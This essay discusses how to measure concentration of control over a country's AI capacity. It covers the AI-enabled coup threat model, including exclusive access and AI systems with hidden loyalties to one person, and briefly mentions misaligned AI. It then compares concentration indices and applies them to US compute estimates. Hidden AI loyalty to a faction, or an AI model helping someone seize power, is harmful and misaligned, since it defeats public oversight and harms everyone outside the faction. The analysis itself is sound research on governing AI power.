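# Measuring how concentrated control over AI is within one country

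## What it means to count the hands on a country's AI

Control over artificial intelligence (AI) within a country can be spread across many organisations or held by very few. Training or running advanced AI requires specialised chips, models and skilled staff, which together make up an actor's AI capacity. Only a few developers produce frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available at the time. If few enough people control these models, they might use them to take power over everyone else.

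Economists have long measured how concentrated markets are, and political scientists have studied how rulers divide their armed forces to guard against coups, but no established index measures how concentrated control over AI capacity is. Such an index first needs a unit to count. A reasonable candidate is the hand, an actor that can direct a substantial part of national AI capacity without another actor's consent. The danger comes from a faction, a small group acting together to gain power that it does not lawfully hold. A faction captures an actor when it gains the power to direct that actor's AI capacity, whether by force, law, payment, purchase or a position inside.

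### Exclusive access, between projects and inside them

The main argument for counting comes from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research institute Forethought. They name three things that would make a coup easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them alone, developers could build systems with a hidden loyalty, and a few people could gain exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Open and hidden loyalties become most dangerous once governments and armies use AI widely. Exclusive access is a threat even without such wide use, and it is the risk that depends most directly on how many people have access. Davidson and colleagues argue that if everyone had the same capabilities, different actors could keep each other in check. They had in mind AI that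 beats the best human experts in these fields, well beyond what existed in April 2025.

They expect access to narrow in two places: between AI projects, and inside the leading ones.

The number of frontier developers may fall. Training runs are getting more expensive, so fewer organisations can afford them. An estimate they cite puts the largest at over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The first project to automate AI research could also gain a large lead over its rivals, or a government might merge projects to protect models from foreign spies or to pool chips. When they wrote, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions.

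Measured by computing power, the country still had more than one leading AI developer at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who holds and uses AI chips, covers five large American developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its median estimates range from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Test scores and chips measure different things, so finding three leaders by test scores and five by chips doesn't show a trend. A lead also may not last, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If a danger begins at a fixed level of capability, developers on modest budgets may eventually reach it, which increases the number of holders. If more capability always brings more advantage, the developers who can keep raising their spending stay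 ahead.

Inside a project, the question is who may use the best model and on what terms. In early 2025, employees could use versions with few safeguards, and the public got more restricted ones some months later. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow for both groups. They expect companies to withhold dangerous capabilities, possibly from their own staff as well, while a chief executive could demand unrestricted access for productivity and a head of state could do so for national security. Researchers currently need the models to do their jobs, but would not if AI systems took over the research. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that one group inside a company could also win out over the others in an internal struggle.

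Some recent evidence suggests that access is tightening. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people in both were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Their motive is safety, but the effect on access would be the one Davidson and colleagues predicted. These sources describe a gap between the companies and the public. How many people inside the companies can freely use the strongest models is a separate question, and harder for outsiders to check. Davidson and colleagues noted that in April 2025 no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do.

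A count of firms falls when two developers merge, but stays the same when the number of people with real access inside a developer drops from a thousand to five.

### Owning, using, directing and stopping

Chips, models and staff are seldom all in one organization. One company buys the chips, and a cloud provider, often the same company, installs them and rents out computing time. A model developer rents that time to train and run its models, and users reach the models through the developer's products or the cloud provider's.

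The companies that own AI computing power are not always the ones that use it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users among the five developers, own almost none of what they use. Most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. Some companies have several roles. Google, for example, owns chips, develops models, rents computing power to Anthropic and rents some from SpaceX.

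It helps to separate four kinds of control:

- Owning capacity means holding title to the chips or the rights to a model.
- Using it means getting work out of it.
- Directing it means deciding what it works on, for whom and under which restrictions.
- Stopping it means being able to cut it off.

A data-centre campus in Indiana shows how the first two can differ. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the campus had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to some 470,000 H100s. Amazon owns the chips, and Anthropic is presumably the only user or by far the largest.

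Using AI resources is also different from directing them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's Claude models, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that these sales took up a tenth of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. Anthropic pays for those chips and books the revenue, but it may not have operational control over them, in which case it could not switch them to research. The difference is clearer still for end users. OpenAI serves around a billion people, but nobody would count each of them as controlling its AI.

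An actor counts as a hand only if it directs some of the country's AI, so an owner that has leased out its chips does not count in ordinary times. The owner could break the lease and take the chips back, but it would then have computing power without any right to the tenant's models or staff.

Stopping is the kind of control that people most easily mistake for directing. The US government used it on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not screen out only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer but kept its other models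 available. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on July 1 that the company had restored global access to Fable 5.

The department's legal authority was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the claim of jurisdiction over an AI model novel, and a customer sued to have the directive struck down. The directive still worked within hours, but it gave the department no way to set the models a task, so Commerce did not gain a hand under the definition above.

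In the second letter, on June 26, however, Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. An official who can block everyone and then grant exceptions is choosing who gets access, and a faction that controlled the exceptions could make access exclusive without directing how any chips are used. The power to refuse access therefore needs its own count.

### Firms, agencies and individuals

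An actor can be a firm, a government agency or a single person. The choice of unit matters because each can produce a different measure of concentration for the same country in the same month.

In the United States in June 2026, the number of hands depends on the unit. If the unit is the firm, Epoch AI's five developers are the obvious starting list, and five is a plausible count if each can direct its own capacity. If the unit is the agency, the licence letter doesn't add to the count, because Commerce could only stop models, not direct them. Still, a single department used the letter to shut off two of one developer's leading models. Mayer Brown also notes that a second developer, at the government's request, at first limited its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. When individuals are counted, the Anthropic directive points to one person,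 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed it. Within companies, the count depends on whether a chief executive can give orders without anyone else's approval.

Firms, individuals and government agencies are each relevant to a different part of the exclusive-access argument. Counting firms measures how concentrated control is across AI projects. Measuring concentration within a project requires counting individuals as well. Agencies matter because a government can merge projects, demand access or decide who else gets access.

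The units also differ in how much a faction must do to gain any control. In a 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson pointed out that a company has exclusive access to its own best models by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene substantially in development to get the same access. A president may therefore have a great deal of lawful authority but, for the moment, no control over the country's AI.

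### How many hands a faction needs

A higher count is safer in some circumstances, but assuming so is badly wrong in others. Simple arithmetic distinguishes the two cases.

Suppose a country has five hands, and a faction has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each. The 10 per cent is an invented figure, since nobody has measured the real one. Suppose too that the five attempts are independent, which shared owners or cloud providers would undermine. The chance of capturing at least *k* hands out of *n*, when each falls with probability *p*, is the binomial sum

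P(at least *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *p*^*j* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), for *j* from *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* hands from *n*. All five escape with probability 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent, so at least one falls with probability 41 per cent. At least three fall with probability 0.9 per cent, and all five with probability 0.001 per cent.

A faction that needs only one hand is thus about four times as likely to succeed against five as against one. If it needs all five, its chances are ten thousand times worse. The same calculation for other numbers of hands gives this:

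| Hands in the country | Faction needs one | Faction needs three | Faction needs more than half | Faction needs all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | not possible | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% | 0.015% | 0.00000001% |

In the column for three hands, the faction's chances rise from 0.1 to 7 per cent as the country goes from three hands to ten, because every additional hand is another target when a faction needs a fixed number. Dispersal protects when the faction needs a share of the total, because the number it must capture then grows with the count.

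Even then, dispersal protects only if the faction needs a large enough share. With very many independent hands of equal size, the fraction that falls is close to *p*, so a faction will almost certainly fail if it needs more than that and succeed if it needs less. At *p* = 0.1, dispersal protects well against a faction that needs half of national capacity but not against one that needs a twentieth.

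Some published arguments suggest that a faction could seize power with only a small share of a country's AI. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson suggested that 10 per cent of AI systems secretly loyal to one person could be enough, provided the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis. He was extending a finding about military coups, in which a minority wins by persuading everybody else that the matter is already settled. If the finding carries over to AI capacity, which is uncertain, a faction's success depends less on its own share than on whether the other holders act. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, argues that a small group with AI as good at hacking as Mythos could cause targeted disruption at the right moment and so would not need overwhelming force. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes a related worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims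 its makers did not intend. If one such system is enough for catastrophe, the danger grows with the number of holders of frontier models.

The argument for having many hands on a country's AI depends on rivals being able to resist a coup. Asked why arms makers do not stage coups, Davidson answered that soldiers have to operate the weapons, and that a country buys from several suppliers, who would all have to collude. He added that a coup by one AI company would look much less feasible if a rival's systems ran half the military. How well several developers can obstruct a coup depends on how close they are in capability. Five developers a few weeks apart could probably block one another. If one is two years ahead, the faction may need only that one, so a count of five is misleading.

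The chance of capture may itself change with the number of hands. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western projects that aim at artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. A single project would have more to spend on security and fewer systems to defend, but it would also attract more serious attacks. If a faction needs only one hand, merging five projects into one makes the country safer as long as the merged project's chance of capture stays below 41 per cent. If the faction would have needed three of the five, the merged project's chance has to be below 0.9 per cent, about a twelfth of the chance for each original project. Forethought's best guess, which it holds with much uncertainty, is that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

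## Concentration indices and what each one assumes

The arithmetic so far treated every actor as the same size. Developers differ in size, so a measure of concentration has to start from their shares. Here *s*₁ is the share of national AI capacity that the largest actor holds, *s*₂ is the share of the next largest, and so on down to *s*ₙ, with all the shares adding up to 1. Each index reduces these shares to a single number and loses different information in doing so.

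*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) sorts measures of structural power into six families. One family, concentration measures, equates power with an uneven spread of resources or control across a whole system, which is already a strong assumption. None of the formulas below has a term for a shared owner, a common supplier or an actor's willingness to use what it has.

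### Five formulas

The simplest index is the combined share of the largest *k* actors, which economists call the concentration ratio:

CR(*k*) = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ

The concentration ratio, the combined share of the *k* largest actors, requires data only on those actors and the total. The choice of *k* is arbitrary, though, and the ratio ignores differences among the leaders. Four actors with 20 per cent each have the same combined share as one with 77 per cent and three with 1 per cent each.

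The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares. With shares in per cent, it runs from almost 0 to 10,000 for a single actor:

HHI = 10,000 · (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) sums the squares of actors' percentage shares, which gives large actors most of the weight. One actor with 40 per cent contributes 1,600 points, while forty actors with 1 per cent each contribute 40 points in total. HHI/10,000 is also the chance that two units of computing power picked at random belong to the same actor. As Akimitsu (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Albert Hirschman introduced the index in 1945, before Orris Herfindahl did. Hirschman was studying how a large state turns its partners' dependence on trade into political power, so the index was used to study power before it was used in antitrust.

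Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number, the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same HHI. An HHI of 2,500, for example, corresponds to four equal firms. Morris Adelman proposed this interpretation for firms in 1969. Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera applied the same formula to political parties in 1979, because a plain count gives a party with one seat as much weight as a party with two hundred.

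Shannon entropy comes from information theory. It measures how uncertain an observer would be about who owns a randomly chosen unit of capacity:

*H* = −(*s*₁ ln *s*₁ + *s*₂ ln *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ ln *s*ₙ)

Raising *e* to the power *H* also converts *H* into a number of equal-sized actors, here called the entropy number. The entropy number gives small actors more weight than the effective number does.

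The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, compares every actor with every other:

*G* = Σ |*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ| / 2*n*, summed over all ordered pairs *i*, *j*

It is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one actor out of very many holds everything.

### Mergers, splits and newcomers

A merger between actors with shares *a* and *b*, in per cent, raises the HHI by 2*ab*. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* gives the example of firms with 20 and 5 per cent, whose merger adds 200 points. A split into the same two parts takes the 200 points away again. Newcomers that are individually tiny add almost nothing themselves, and they lower the HHI only by the share they take from the incumbents. The other indices can behave quite differently, as these invented markets show:

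| Market | Largest two | HHI | Effective number | Entropy number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms with 25% each | 50% | 2,500 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Two of the four merge | 75% | 3,750 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| The other two merge as well | 100% | 5,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| One of the four splits in half | 50% | 2,188 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 0.15 |
| 96 tiny newcomers take 1% from the four | 49.5% | 2,450 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.95 |
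| One firm with 50%, 100 firms with 0.5% each | 50.5% | 2,525 | 4.0 | 20 | 0.49 |
| One firm with 50%, 10,000 firms sharing the rest | 50% | 2,500 | 4.0 | 200 | 0.50 |

The Gini coefficient is a poor measure of how many actors share control. It is zero for the four equal firms, rises if two of them merge or one splits, and returns to zero once the four have become two equal firms. Adding 96 tiny firms pushes it almost to its maximum, although the four large firms lose only 1 per cent of the total. The coefficient works better for a fixed population. Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, calculated it for the number of news sources that individuals use in 36 countries. An analyst could also calculate it for access to the best models among a developer's staff, since employees who lose access still count in the population.

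Entropy has a different drawback, which is that it is sensitive to the number of small holders. In the last two rows the leading firm holds half of everything, but the entropy number rises from 20 to 200 as the other half is split into smaller pieces. A researcher who found more owners of a few chips each would therefore make the country look safer. The HHI hardly changes, which makes it useful for AI because large holders are easier to identify than small ones.

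### How many actors make up half

Although the HHI is not very sensitive to small actors, it doesn't measure how hard a country is to take over. A market of four equal firms scores 2,500, and a market with one firm holding half and many very small firms sharing the rest scores about the same, so both have an effective number of about four. To control half of the capacity, a faction would have to capture two firms in the first market but only the largest firm in the second.

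This follows because an HHI sets only loose bounds on the largest actor's share, *s*₁. The sum of the squared shares cannot be greater than the largest share, so *s*₁ is at least HHI/10,000. The sum also cannot be less than the square of the largest share, so *s*₁ is at most the square root of HHI/10,000. With an HHI of 2,500, the largest actor may hold anything from 25 to 50 per cent, and the two markets lie at opposite ends of that range.

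A more direct approach is to fix the share *q* that a faction needs and find the threshold coalition, the smallest set of actors that together hold it. Its size is

*T*(*q*) = the smallest *k* for which *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ ≥ *q*

Blockchain researchers call this number the Nakamoto coefficient, after the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. Balaji Srinivasan and Leland Lee proposed it in 2017. In Bitcoin the threshold comes from the design of the system, because anyone with more than half of the computing power behind the ledger can rewrite recent transactions. Some other blockchains stall if a third of the voting stake refuses to take part, and for them a third is the natural threshold. No such rule fixes the share of a country's AI that a faction would need, and the answer depends heavily on the share assumed:

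| Share the faction needs | Four firms with 25% each | One firm with 50%, 100 firms with 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Just over 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 60% | 3 | 21 |
| 75% | 3 | 51 |

The country with the giant is easier to take if the faction needs half of AI capacity, but much harder if it needs three-quarters, because the faction would then have to capture fifty small firms as well. At Davidson's figure of 10 per cent, one firm is enough in either country. Raising the threshold from exactly half to just over half also adds a firm to the coalition in each country, and the errors in real estimates of AI capacity are far larger than that step. Anyone who publishes a threshold coalition should therefore give it for several thresholds.

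The size of the coalition still does not show how likely a faction is to capture its members. Suppose the faction has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each actor, the invented figure used earlier, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of gaining at least half of national capacity is then 5.2 per cent with the four equal firms and 10 per cent with the giant and its fringe. Its chance of gaining at least three-quarters is 0.4 per cent with the equal firms and practically zero with the giant and its fringe.

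The HHI determines the variance of the share of capacity that the faction captures. If each actor falls independently with probability *p*, the expected share is *p*, however capacity is distributed, and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) · HHI/10,000. At *p* = 0.1, the standard deviation is 15 percentage points with an HHI of 2,500 and 3 points with 100 equal actors. A lower HHI therefore generally makes an extreme outcome less likely. But two countries with the same HHI can have quite different chances of crossing the threshold that matters, so the HHI can supplement the threshold coalition but cannot replace it.

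### The antitrust mark of 1,800

The obvious benchmark for a high HHI in AI is the one in the US merger guidelines. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) call a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800. A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, and one of six scores 1,667. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a firm with over 30 per cent of the market. The merging companies can rebut the presumption, and the guidelines do not bind courts, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) points out.

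The agencies have also changed the threshold for calling a market highly concentrated. It was 1,800 from 1982 until 2010, when they raised it to 2,500, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, a law firm's briefing. They returned to 1,800 in 2023, saying that it better reflected the law and the risk to competition. A market of five equal firms therefore went from moderately to highly concentrated that year, even if nothing about the firms had changed.

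The second Trump administration kept the 2023 merger guidelines (The Global Legal Post), and officials apply them to AI. Brown (January 2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reported that an FTC lawyer thinks they help the agency judge AI mergers. The guidelines' concentration threshold therefore still matters to AI companies, but it concerns competition between sellers.

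Economists disagree about how much an HHI shows even about that. Akimitsu's literature review cites Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers. The result also depends on where the analyst draws the market's boundaries. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 while it fell locally. The boundaries matter at least as much for AI. Akimitsu's own HHIs range from about 1,150 for the use of frontier models to 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

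The 1,800 threshold is not based on a faction's ability to capture a firm or on what it could do afterwards. At exactly 1,800, the largest firm could hold from about 19 to 42 per cent. A faction that needed 40 per cent might therefore have to capture three firms if the largest held 19 per cent, but only one if it held 42.

A British media case shows that a test of competition and a test of political influence can give different results. In 2017 Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to take over Sky, a European broadcaster with a large news operation. The European Commission cleared the deal on competition grounds. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at media plurality, meaning whether enough different people control the news, and concluded that the deal might be expected to operate against the public interest. It wanted Fox to give up Sky News entirely, and the merger never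 went through. The economist Andrea Prat describes the case in *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, a 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Sky had about 6 per cent of the British public's attention to news and Murdoch's News Corp had about 3 per cent. By the 2*ab* rule, combining them would have added some 36 points to an HHI of attention, well short of the 100 that American agencies look for.

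### An index built from the harm

Prat's own index is based on the harm that a media owner could do. In a piece published by the World Economic Forum (2014), he asks how far an owner could shift the vote if the owner's only aim were to help one party and the audience took the news at face value. The answer is an upper limit, which is useful for regulators who want to guard against the worst case. It does not predict whether any owner will try.

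The index uses each source's attention share *a*, the average fraction of attention it receives across all voters. A voter who follows four news sources gives each a quarter of their attention, and a voter who follows only one gives it everything. Kennedy and Prat use an invented country to show how attention share differs from reach and market share. A third of voters watch only one television channel, another third watch a rival channel and read a newspaper, and the rest use a second newspaper and two websites. Each of the six sources reaches a third of voters and has half of its own market. Yet the channel whose viewers use no other source has an attention share of one-third, while the rival channel has one-sixth and each website has one-ninth.

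The power index then takes a few lines. Two candidates, A and B, stand for election, and with honest reporting B would receive a share *s* of the vote. An owner with attention share *a* puts everything behind A and wins over that fraction of the electorate, which leaves B with (1 − *a*)*s*. The owner can still force a tie as long as this is no more than one-half, so the strongest candidate B whom the owner can stop satisfies

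(1 − *a*)*s* = ½, or *s* = 1 / (2(1 − *a*))

With honest reporting, B would have led A by *s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1. Substituting for *s* gives the largest lead that the owner can wipe out:

power = *a* / (1 − *a*)

Once *a* reaches one-half, power is 1 and the owner can decide any election. In the invented country, the channel with the captive audience has a power of one-half, so it can turn a 75–25 defeat for its candidate into a tie. The rival channel can turn at most a 60–40 defeat into a tie.

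The derivation assumes that the owner ignores profit and reputation, that no voter notices the bias or switches to another source, and that the other outlets carry on as before. The working paper *Media Power* (Prat, 2015) shows that *a*/(1 − *a*) also corresponds to voters who remember a single news item. If voters' memories vary in whatever way suits the owner best, the limit is roughly twice as high, so the formula gives the simplest worst case rather than the most extreme one.

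Prat applied it to a 2012 telephone survey of about 3,000 Americans. News Corp, which then owned Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, scored 0.221, Comcast 0.153 and Time Warner 0.120. A lead of 22 percentage points is larger than the winner's margin in almost every US presidential election. News Corp's score was 0.419 in the full worst case. The same industry looked harmless by the usual antitrust measure, the HHI, for which Prat cites values of 545 for radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers. The two findings are compatible because a market can contain many news sources while most voters use only a few.

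The actual influence is probably much smaller, and hard to pin down. If only a fraction *ν* of voters are naive enough to be swayed, power becomes *νa*/(1 − *νa*). Studies of Fox News's spread across cable networks between 1996 and 2000 estimated that it gained Republicans up to 0.7 percentage points. Prat could match that figure by assuming that only 8.5 per cent of voters were naive, which cut News Corp's score to 0.016 and left it with about a one-in-ten chance of swinging a presidential election. He also discusses another estimate of the channel's influence, which implies a score for Fox News at least six times as high as the first estimate does. The ranking of the companies was much more stable than their scores.

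A 2017 survey confirms how much a captive audience matters. Facebook reached 52 per cent of American respondents and News Corp 46 per cent, but Kennedy and Prat calculated a power of 0.06 for Facebook and 0.12 for News Corp. The LSE Business Review (2018) explains that Fox News viewers use fewer other sources than most people do. News Corp scored lower than in 2012, but its power may not have fallen, because the 2017 survey was online and asked about a different list of sources. Weighting the respondents to match the population also changes the scores. Kennedy and Prat's (2018) slides on the 2017 data, *Where Do People Get Their News?*, give News Corp 0.116 before weighting and 0.184 afterwards.

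### What an AI version would have to specify

Prat's formula, applied to shares of AI capacity, gives different results for the two markets that have the same HHI. Each of the four equal firms has a power of 0.33, while the firm with half of the total capacity has a power of 1. But Prat derived the formula for elections, and an AI version would need a counterpart for each part of his argument.

The first requirement is a rule for who wins. An election has one, and a seizure of power does not. As an illustration, suppose that a faction holds a share *a* of capacity, that a fraction *w* of the remaining capacity acts against it, and that the side with more capacity prevails. The faction wins if *a* is greater than *w*(1 − *a*), so it can overcome any resistance below

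*w* = *a* / (1 − *a*)

This is Prat's expression with a different meaning. A faction with 10 per cent of capacity would succeed if less than 11 per cent of the rest resisted. In Davidson's scenario, the other 90 per cent did nothing, so *w* is zero. The rule is crude because it ignores any lead in capability.

That illustration fits a faction that uses AI as a weapon, for hacking or planning. If the danger is that other people rely on AI that secretly serves the faction, Prat's attention shares are the better model, and the analyst has to decide whose reliance to count. The natural candidates are the institutions a faction would need to command or paralyse, such as the armed forces, the police, ministries and power companies, each with a weight. An army that relies on one developer's systems is like the voter with one television channel. Having three developers makes it safer only if they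 can do the same work, because a supplier of payroll software is no check on the supplier of drone guidance.

If Prat's model were applied to AI, the naive fraction *ν* would be the proportion of users who keep relying on a captured system. It could be close to 1 if the system's loyalty is well hidden, and much lower in an open power grab, when commanders would have reason to switch the system off. The model also assumes that an owner can make every newsroom obey. The equivalent assumption for AI is that whoever controls a developer controls its models, and whether that holds depends on how the company works internally.

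An AI version would also need different data. Prat could calculate his index because the Pew Research Center had asked individual voters which news sources they used. An AI index would need a register showing which public bodies and essential companies depend on which developers, for which tasks, and how quickly they could change supplier. Sales figures and chip counts could not replace it, for the same reason that reach and market share could not distinguish the six sources in Kennedy and Prat's invented country.

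## What the indices show for the United States

The best data for an American index are Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power that five developers had available in December 2025. The calculations below measure only this part of AI capacity, because staff and models are harder to add up than chips.

### Computing power by user

The medians and 90 per cent intervals in this table come from Epoch AI. The shares and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) are calculated from the medians.

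| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Points in the HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
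| Total | 6,127,000 | | | 2,219 |

An HHI of 2,219 is equivalent to 4.5 developers of equal size. The two largest developers hold 54 per cent of this computing power, so a faction that needed half of it would have to capture at least two developers. It would need at least three for 60 per cent and four for 75 per cent. If the faction had a 10 per cent chance of capturing each developer, independently of the others, it would have a 1.5 per cent chance of gaining at least half of the computing power. With five equal developers, that chance would be 0.9 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is invented for illustration.

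The index is above the antitrust mark of 1,800, but that tells us nothing, because five actors cannot score below 2,000 whatever their sizes.

The intervals are wide enough that DeepMind may well have been ahead of OpenAI. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the probability that OpenAI led is only about 60 per cent. Anthropic's interval also overlaps OpenAI's, but Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic had much less than OpenAI, partly because OpenAI raised about 50 per cent more money in 2025.

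The HHI is less sensitive to estimation error than the ranking is. Moving one developer at a time to either end of its interval, with the other four at their medians, gives HHI values from 2,160 to 2,449. DeepMind would drop to third place at the bottom of its interval, but the HHI would still be 2,219. If all five errors pushed the HHI in the same direction, it could be as low as 2,061 or as high as 2,808, equivalent to 4.9 or 3.6 developers with equal shares.

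The threshold coalition changes more easily. If Meta's laboratory were at the top of its interval and the others at their medians, the two largest developers would hold 49.9 per cent, so a faction that needed half would have to capture three developers. No combination of values within the intervals gives a single developer half.

The five estimates also rest on very different evidence. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts that into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the main estimate. Anthropic's figure starts from 1.4 gigawatts, which OpenAI, a competitor, reported in a memo to its own investors. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 implies a lower figure, since it was $6.8 billion, or 42 per cent of OpenAI's.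 Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have grown mostly late in the year or paid less for its chips. If Anthropic had only 42 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, the HHI would be about 2,320.

For DeepMind and Meta the main uncertainty is how much their parent companies allot to them. Epoch AI calls parts of these estimates guesswork.

The HHI depends about as much on definitions as on measurement. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI's figure probably excludes. Those chips may have equalled up to a quarter of that figure, and adding a full quarter to it raises the HHI to about 2,330. OpenAI shared in the revenue but did not control the chips, so under the definition of a hand they count as Microsoft's.

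### Computing power by owner

The list of owners is quite different. Google had about 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Meta 2.31 million, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data gives about 852,000 for CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, and 550,000 for xAI, now part of SpaceX. For Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, the table uses rounded figures from press coverage of the same dataset. The five largest owners hold 71 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, which matches Epoch AI's own total for them.

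| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of the seven | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 | 32% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 22% | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 16% | 12% |
| Meta | 2.31 | 15% | 12% |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 6% | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | 4% | 3% |

Among these seven owners, the HHI is about 2,060 and the effective number is 4.9. The two largest again hold 54 per cent. The indices do not show that the two lists contain different companies. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave own half of the total but are not among the five users. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the owners because they are tenants.

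Google owns far more computing power than its AI lab, DeepMind, uses. New chips take weeks or months to install, and Epoch AI estimates that about 69 per cent of Google's chips, or 3.42 million H100-equivalents, were running at the end of 2025. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's computing power for machine learning went to Google Cloud. DeepMind's models may have taken about 35 per cent of that half, mostly to serve business customers, and about 57 per cent of the other half. In total, DeepMind used about 46 per cent of the running capacity, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Meta had no cloud business, but it also used about half of its running chips for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

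Neither list quite fits the idea of a hand. Google's management could presumably move chips from advertising to DeepMind without asking anyone outside the company, but it could not do the same with the chips it rents out. If everything that Google and Meta run for themselves is counted, Google would have about 2.3 million H100-equivalents and Meta 1.8 million, putting both ahead of OpenAI. The HHI would rise by only about 70 points, to about 2,290, even though this count gives a quite different view of who is in charge.

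### The owners and users without names

Both indices leave out everyone Epoch AI does not list separately. For owners, this omission is large enough to change the conclusion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips. Subtracting their chips and those of the seven American companies leaves about 3.3 million H100-equivalents whose owners are not named.

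Whether the ownership of American AI chips counts as highly concentrated by the antitrust standard, an HHI above 1,800, depends on the unnamed owners. If none of them is American, the American HHI stays at about 2,060. If all of them are American and tiny, it falls to about 1,400. It drops below 1,800 once small American owners hold more than about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a third of the unnamed total.

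Some of these owners are certainly foreign. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia made 15 per cent of its 2025 data-centre revenue from "sovereign AI" projects, which are meant to strengthen the AI capacity of countries other than the United States. Other owners are American, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. Dozens of smaller cloud companies may hold most of the remainder. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialised AI clouds in the United States and Europe combined, which suggests that the others are small.

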